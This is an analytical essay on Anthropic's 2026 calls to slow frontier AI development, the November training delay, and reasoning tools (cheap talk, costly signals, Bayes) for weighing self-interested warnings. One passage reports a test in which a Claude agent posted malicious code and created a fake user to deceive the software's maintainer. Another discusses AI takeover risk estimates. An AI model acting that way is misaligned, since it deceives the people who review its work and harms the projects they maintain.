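In the newsletter *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the company that was winning the race help decide its speed. He wrote that Amodei was very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". This is a fair comment on priorities, but weaker evidence about whether the plan was sincere, since a company that expected its competitors to carry on would still need money to compete with them.

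By the end of November, Amodei had moved further from the language of the June essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

A person can think a pause undesirable now and still want the option for later. Calling a pause "infeasible" is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in June to help build the systems that would make one feasible. Amodei may have meant only that a complete halt could not happen under present conditions, which Favaro and Clark would have accepted. Still, anyone who had taken the June essay as a sign that Anthropic was starting to favor a pause now had good reason to doubt it, as ControlAI had told them at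 the time.

In the same sentence, Amodei promised that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise does not depend on competitors, and it goes further than the June essay, which treated a pause by one lab as achievable but not very useful. However, Anthropic alone would decide when the condition had been met.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Amodei had little choice but to believe careful management could make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of raising the race's standards by leading it. Mowshowitz supported much of the legislation Amodei proposed, but considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and worried that the company's success would lead others to race faster.

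### The coalition statement and the protest

By then, many people who had once regarded Anthropic as an ally had lost patience with it. In mid-November, a few days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, said in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, spoke to them.

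Nolan linked both events to a wider break between Anthropic and AI safety researchers, several of whom had turned against the company in recent months. Some of them argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. That charge concerns Anthropic's conduct, so better wording in June would not have answered it. The protesters wanted to ban a process that Favaro and Clark had described as probably partly under way.

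The protest also counts against one part of ControlAI's theory. If Anthropic wrote the June essay to keep safety campaigners quiet, the essay failed within six months. ControlAI also named employees and politicians as intended audiences. The essay may have worked better on them, but Coxon's resignation and the Senate's alarm in September suggest that it did not calm them all.

### Six weeks, and 14 days

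Eleven days after the protest, Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining and said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He said the company had decided that "we would require a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time.

This is close to Anthropic's earlier promise, in its old Responsible Scaling Policy, to hold back a model until the safeguards were good enough, but this time Anthropic did it by choice. A company gives up as much by stopping voluntarily as it does when a policy requires it to stop, but outsiders could not have counted on this decision in advance and cannot count on the next one.

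In the months before it announced the transfer of more than 100 technical employees on 30 November, Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of others to alignment, security and related work. Constantin reported that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. The pause had already delayed some launches. It may have cost Anthropic more in the short term than the training delay, because a finished model can earn money at once, unlike one that has not begun pretraining.

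Amodei asked Congress for a law that would apply similar restraints to every frontier developer. Anthropic's own measures were weaker than the proposed rules in at least one respect:

| Restraint | Amodei's proposal for the law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before a much stronger model helps to improve future ones | 60 to 90 days | 14 days, as a trial |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Required at frontier companies | Evaluators have begun work |
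| Holding back models whose safeguards lag | Government can block training or deployment | Anthropic decides, and has delayed one model by at least six weeks |

The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. He called the wait an experiment that might grow longer, and argued that even two weeks would give researchers more time to study a new model before it contributed to the next. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), judged that he had committed the company to only "a small step towards slowing down". Anthropic's reasoning about competition explains why it would accept a shorter wait than it wants for everyone, but not why 14 days is the right length.

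The time Anthropic lost to the delay is easier to estimate than the money. If, for illustration, it was three months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. If METR's estimate applies, Anthropic also gave up about as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks a year earlier. But Amodei said in a footnote that smaller-scale research had continued, so the company would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Dearnaley pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, in which case Anthropic lost little ground to its best-known competitor. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

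One of StanislavKrym's readers, Archimedes, wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, answered that Amodei had made the statement so publicly that an employee would probably expose him if it were a cover for racing ahead. That would require someone to risk their job. The embedded evaluators could check more reliably if they can see when Anthropic planned to start the run and how it used its chips in the meantime.

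In June, ControlAI predicted that Amodei might speak out less against people who wanted a pause, and that "little will change in terms of actions". But in November he spoke out against a pause, in plainer terms than those in the June essay. The prediction about actions was more accurate, though not entirely right. Anthropic kept using AI to speed up its research, as ControlAI expected, but it also let in evaluators and delayed a model without an agreement with anyone to do so.

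## How far a speaker's interest counts against a warning

Critics and defenders of the June essay have mostly argued about Anthropic's motives. Motives can help a reader judge whether the company believes its warning, but people often treat that answer as also settling whether Anthropic profits from the warning and whether the warning is true. These three questions can have any combination of answers. A company can believe a warning, make money from it and be wrong. A warning made up for profit can also turn out to be true, as when a salesman invents a crime wave to sell burglar alarms and a real one follows.

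### Attacking the speaker and attacking the claim

To argue ad hominem is to reject a view because of something bad about the person who holds it or about that person's situation. In the circumstantial form, the critic alleges that the view rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the legal limits. People may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but they could still be sound. Someone who argues that AI can't be dangerous because Anthropic was about to sell shares makes the same mistake.

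The encyclopedia also describes the tu quoque ("you too") argument, in which someone rejects advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. A neighbour who never exercises can still be right that exercise is good for you. Anthropic's continued work on stronger models therefore doesn't refute its warning about them. That work is still evidence about whether the company believes the warning, since people usually act on what they believe.

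A closely related mistake, the genetic fallacy, is judging a belief by where it came from. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002), a politician takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters demand it. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, nor would her courage make it right if it had cost her campaign money. Similarly, any sacrifice Anthropic makes for safety doesn't make its position right.

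Klement argues that a belief's origin can be relevant, but is harder to use against the belief than for it. If a reliable process such as good eyesight produced the belief, the belief is probably true. An unreliable process usually gives us no evidence either way. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. To conclude that a belief is probably false, a critic has to show that its source is wrong more often than right. So even if Anthropic wrote the June essay purely as marketing, the essay would give us no reason to think the danger more or less likely than we did before.

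The philosophy paper *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* disputes the textbook rule that personal attacks are irrelevant. The rule is too strict for testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word. A factory owner's motives matter a lot if only the owner can measure the smoke, but they don't matter if the neighbours can measure it themselves.

In 1999, Mark Friedberg and colleagues reported that 38% of economic studies of new cancer drugs funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may fund studies of their more promising drugs. Still, a reader who can't rerun the analysis has good reason to discount a favourable company-funded study and to take an unfavourable one more seriously than usual. For the same reason, Anthropic's admission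 that its eightfold productivity figure is inflated deserves more trust than usual.

### What readers have to take on trust

The June essay combines claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't:

| Part of the essay | What an outsider can do | Does Anthropic's interest matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The argument that a pause is hard to verify | Judge the reasoning | No |
| Results on public benchmarks | Rerun the tests on released models | A little, because Anthropic chose which results to show |
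| Productivity figures, the staff poll and success rates | Look for inconsistencies or wait for an outside review | Yes |
| The statement that Anthropic expects it would join a verified pause | Compare it with the company's conduct | Yes, more than anywhere else |

Besides METR's measurements, Favaro and Clark cite two public benchmarks. Researchers outside Anthropic built both, so readers don't need to trust the company about them. In SWE-bench, a model gets real software and a real bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from a few percent to near the maximum in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

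Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and it relies on its own data for that. The evidence for the essay's central claim is therefore the hardest to check. Critics can reasonably discount the internal figures because Anthropic published them. But it would be a fallacy to discount the argument about verification for the same reason, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos no matter who says so.

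### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models how much a listener can learn from a speaker who has an interest in what the listener does. The speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener acts on the speaker's message. Economists call such messages cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending them. In the model, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the listener learns more when the two want similar things.

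Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the company knows it. The public wants precautions that match the danger. The company wants precautions 10 points higher, perhaps because that makes its product seem more important. If the public believed the exact numbers the company reported, the company would add 10 to them, so the public has to ignore exact numbers.

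The company can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The public then assumes the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the company wants precautions of 40, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Below 30 it prefers the lower level and above 30 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. But if it wanted precautions 25 or more points above the danger, the public would learn nothing even from this rough message.

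According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything to a receiver who wants the same thing, but its messages carry no information if the two want opposite things. Anthropic is between these extremes because it shares the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe but also wants to sell Claude. Its general message that the danger is serious is therefore more believable than its estimate of exactly how fast its research is speeding up.

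Readers can't simply correct for Anthropic's bias, because people disagree about its direction. Most critics think the company exaggerates. But in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) argues that Anthropic understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

### When a signal has to cost something

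A speaker can become more believable by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a dishonest speaker. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained this with two groups of job applicants, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. The employer can't tell the groups apart but can see how much education each applicant has. A unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones 0.5.

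Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education costs a weaker applicant 1.5 and a stronger one 0.75, so only the stronger applicant gains by getting it to earn 1 more. The employer can then tell them apart by their education, even though in this example education makes nobody better at the job. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

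Anthropic's conditional statement about pausing has that weakness. Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making it in June, so a cynical company could have made it as easily as a sincere one. Anthropic would have to give up revenue or be seen going back on its word only if the conditions were met. Until then, the statement is little evidence of the company's sincerity, even if Favaro and Clark meant it honestly.

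A non-binding statement can still become useful later. If competitors and governments ever meet the condition, they will see whether Anthropic does what it publicly said it expected to do, and having said it publicly will make it harder for Anthropic to refuse.

A company that slows down without waiting for others can send a stronger signal. Suppose a delay costs $3 billion, and being believed is worth $2 billion to any company. A company that fears a catastrophe also values the extra safety at $2 billion, so its net cost is $1 billion, less than being believed is worth, and it would delay. A cynical company would bear the full $3 billion, so it would not. Anthropic's November delay may have been such a signal, if it was expensive. Its compute purchases are weak evidence, because either kind of company would have made them.

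Spence noted that a reputation can substitute for a costly signal. People who expect to return to a market have a reason to report accurately now so that others will believe them later. Anthropic issues warnings every few months, so exaggerating should eventually hurt it, provided someone compares its old claims with what happened.

### How much the June call should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much the call should change a reader's belief that Anthropic is sincere, meaning that it believes its warning, whether or not it also profits. The reader starts with the odds that Anthropic is sincere, then multiplies them by how many times more likely a sincere company would be to make the call than a purely commercial one that doesn't believe the warning.

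The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a sincere company in Anthropic's position had a 60% chance of making the June call and a purely commercial one had a 30% chance. For a reader who had thought the two equally likely, the call would double the odds that Anthropic was sincere from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

| Belief in sincerity before the call | If a commercial company is half as likely to make it | If it is equally likely | If it is twice as likely |
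|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% |

Evidence that both kinds of company would produce equally often doesn't change the odds. The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus barely change them, since competent lawyers would have insisted on such warnings anyway. The same may be true of warnings about recursive self-improvement, if they are becoming normal in the industry. Axios noted that OpenAI had described recursive self-improvement in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it.

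The last column is for readers who agree with Enderle that the essay was a calculated move to impress investors. They should trust Anthropic less after the call than before it. Two people can therefore read the same essay, reason correctly and disagree more than they did before.

Anthropic's repeated warnings are weaker evidence of its sincerity than independent evidence would be. Three independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely from a sincere company as from an insincere one, would raise a 50% belief that Anthropic is sincere to 89%. But if the June essay, the July commercial and Amodei's September essay all came from a single decision to talk about danger, together they count for little more than one piece of evidence.

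Even proof that Anthropic was sincere would show only what its people believe. The company has long attracted employees who already feared advanced AI, so their fear is weaker evidence of danger than the same fear would be in people who started out as sceptics.

### Similar warnings from outside the company

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave a similar warning three days before the June essay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reported his view that AI beings would soon be much smarter than people. In November, at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

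Hinton left Google in 2023 and has campaigned on AI risk since. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced a $700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support this work. Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so the money is indirectly connected to the company. But the gift is unlikely to have caused Hinton's warnings, because he was giving them well before he received it.

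Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, spoke at the same lectures and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) lists an insurer and a telecoms company among the sponsors, but no frontier AI developer.

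A week later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms immediately because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He thought fixing their security would take months, possibly 6 to 12. He also thought that no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

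Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, whose work looks more important if AI is dangerous. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. His proposal would stop work at OpenAI and at its competitors, so it's hard to see it as a favour to any of them.

He also has a past tie to Anthropic. He was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024, when he left for a government job, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic chose the first trustees, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, but the post gave him no financial stake. He has also been willing to embarrass the company. One of his examples in Toronto was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, then created a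 fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable.

### What agreement adds

A second warning adds the most when the second speaker reached it independently. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and an expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real than if it isn't, one warning raises the chance to 33%. A second, independent warning raises it to 50%. If the second expert is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 33%.

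The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended this reasoning about repeated opinions, but *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that it doesn't hold in general. One reason for doubt is that people who know a field may choose carefully whom to follow, in which case their agreement is some evidence that the person they chose is reliable.

Goldstein's support adds little to the warning. He is a former managing director at the technology investment firm Silver Lake, and much of his case that AI is accelerating repeats Anthropic's own figures. He misread one of them, writing that Claude could run its "operating code" 52 times faster, when the figure is for code that trains a small AI model. His judgement of the proposed pause is more independent, because he works on technology and international security. He pointed out that the essay never mentions China, and that a pause would need controls on the supply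 of chips.

Hinton and Christiano are more independent than that, but they belong to the same research community as many of Anthropic's staff and read much of the same evidence. Christiano said he had been influenced by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company whose system produced it.

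Other informed people rejected the warning. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Giansiracusa told the magazine that Anthropic's evidence about code made AI look helpful but not like "a great leap". Neither professor has an obvious financial interest in whether people believe Anthropic, although Giansiracusa has written two books on algorithms and society and so has a reputation to protect.

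Riedl and Giansiracusa made these comments in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the mathematical results that influenced Christiano. Christiano had more evidence in November, but he admitted that his view about stopping algorithm work wasn't widely held. A reader who quotes only Hinton and Christiano, or only the sceptics, commits another fallacy on the encyclopedia's list by relying on some authorities when the authorities are divided.

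People who can't judge the technical arguments can at least check whose predictions come true. Clark told Axios there is a better than 60% chance that AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, a forecast that can be checked then. One failed forecast wouldn't discredit him, because he left up to a 40% chance of being wrong, but a series of them would. The June essay also forecast that by the end of 2026 models could manage tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. METR will need harder tests to check these forecasts.
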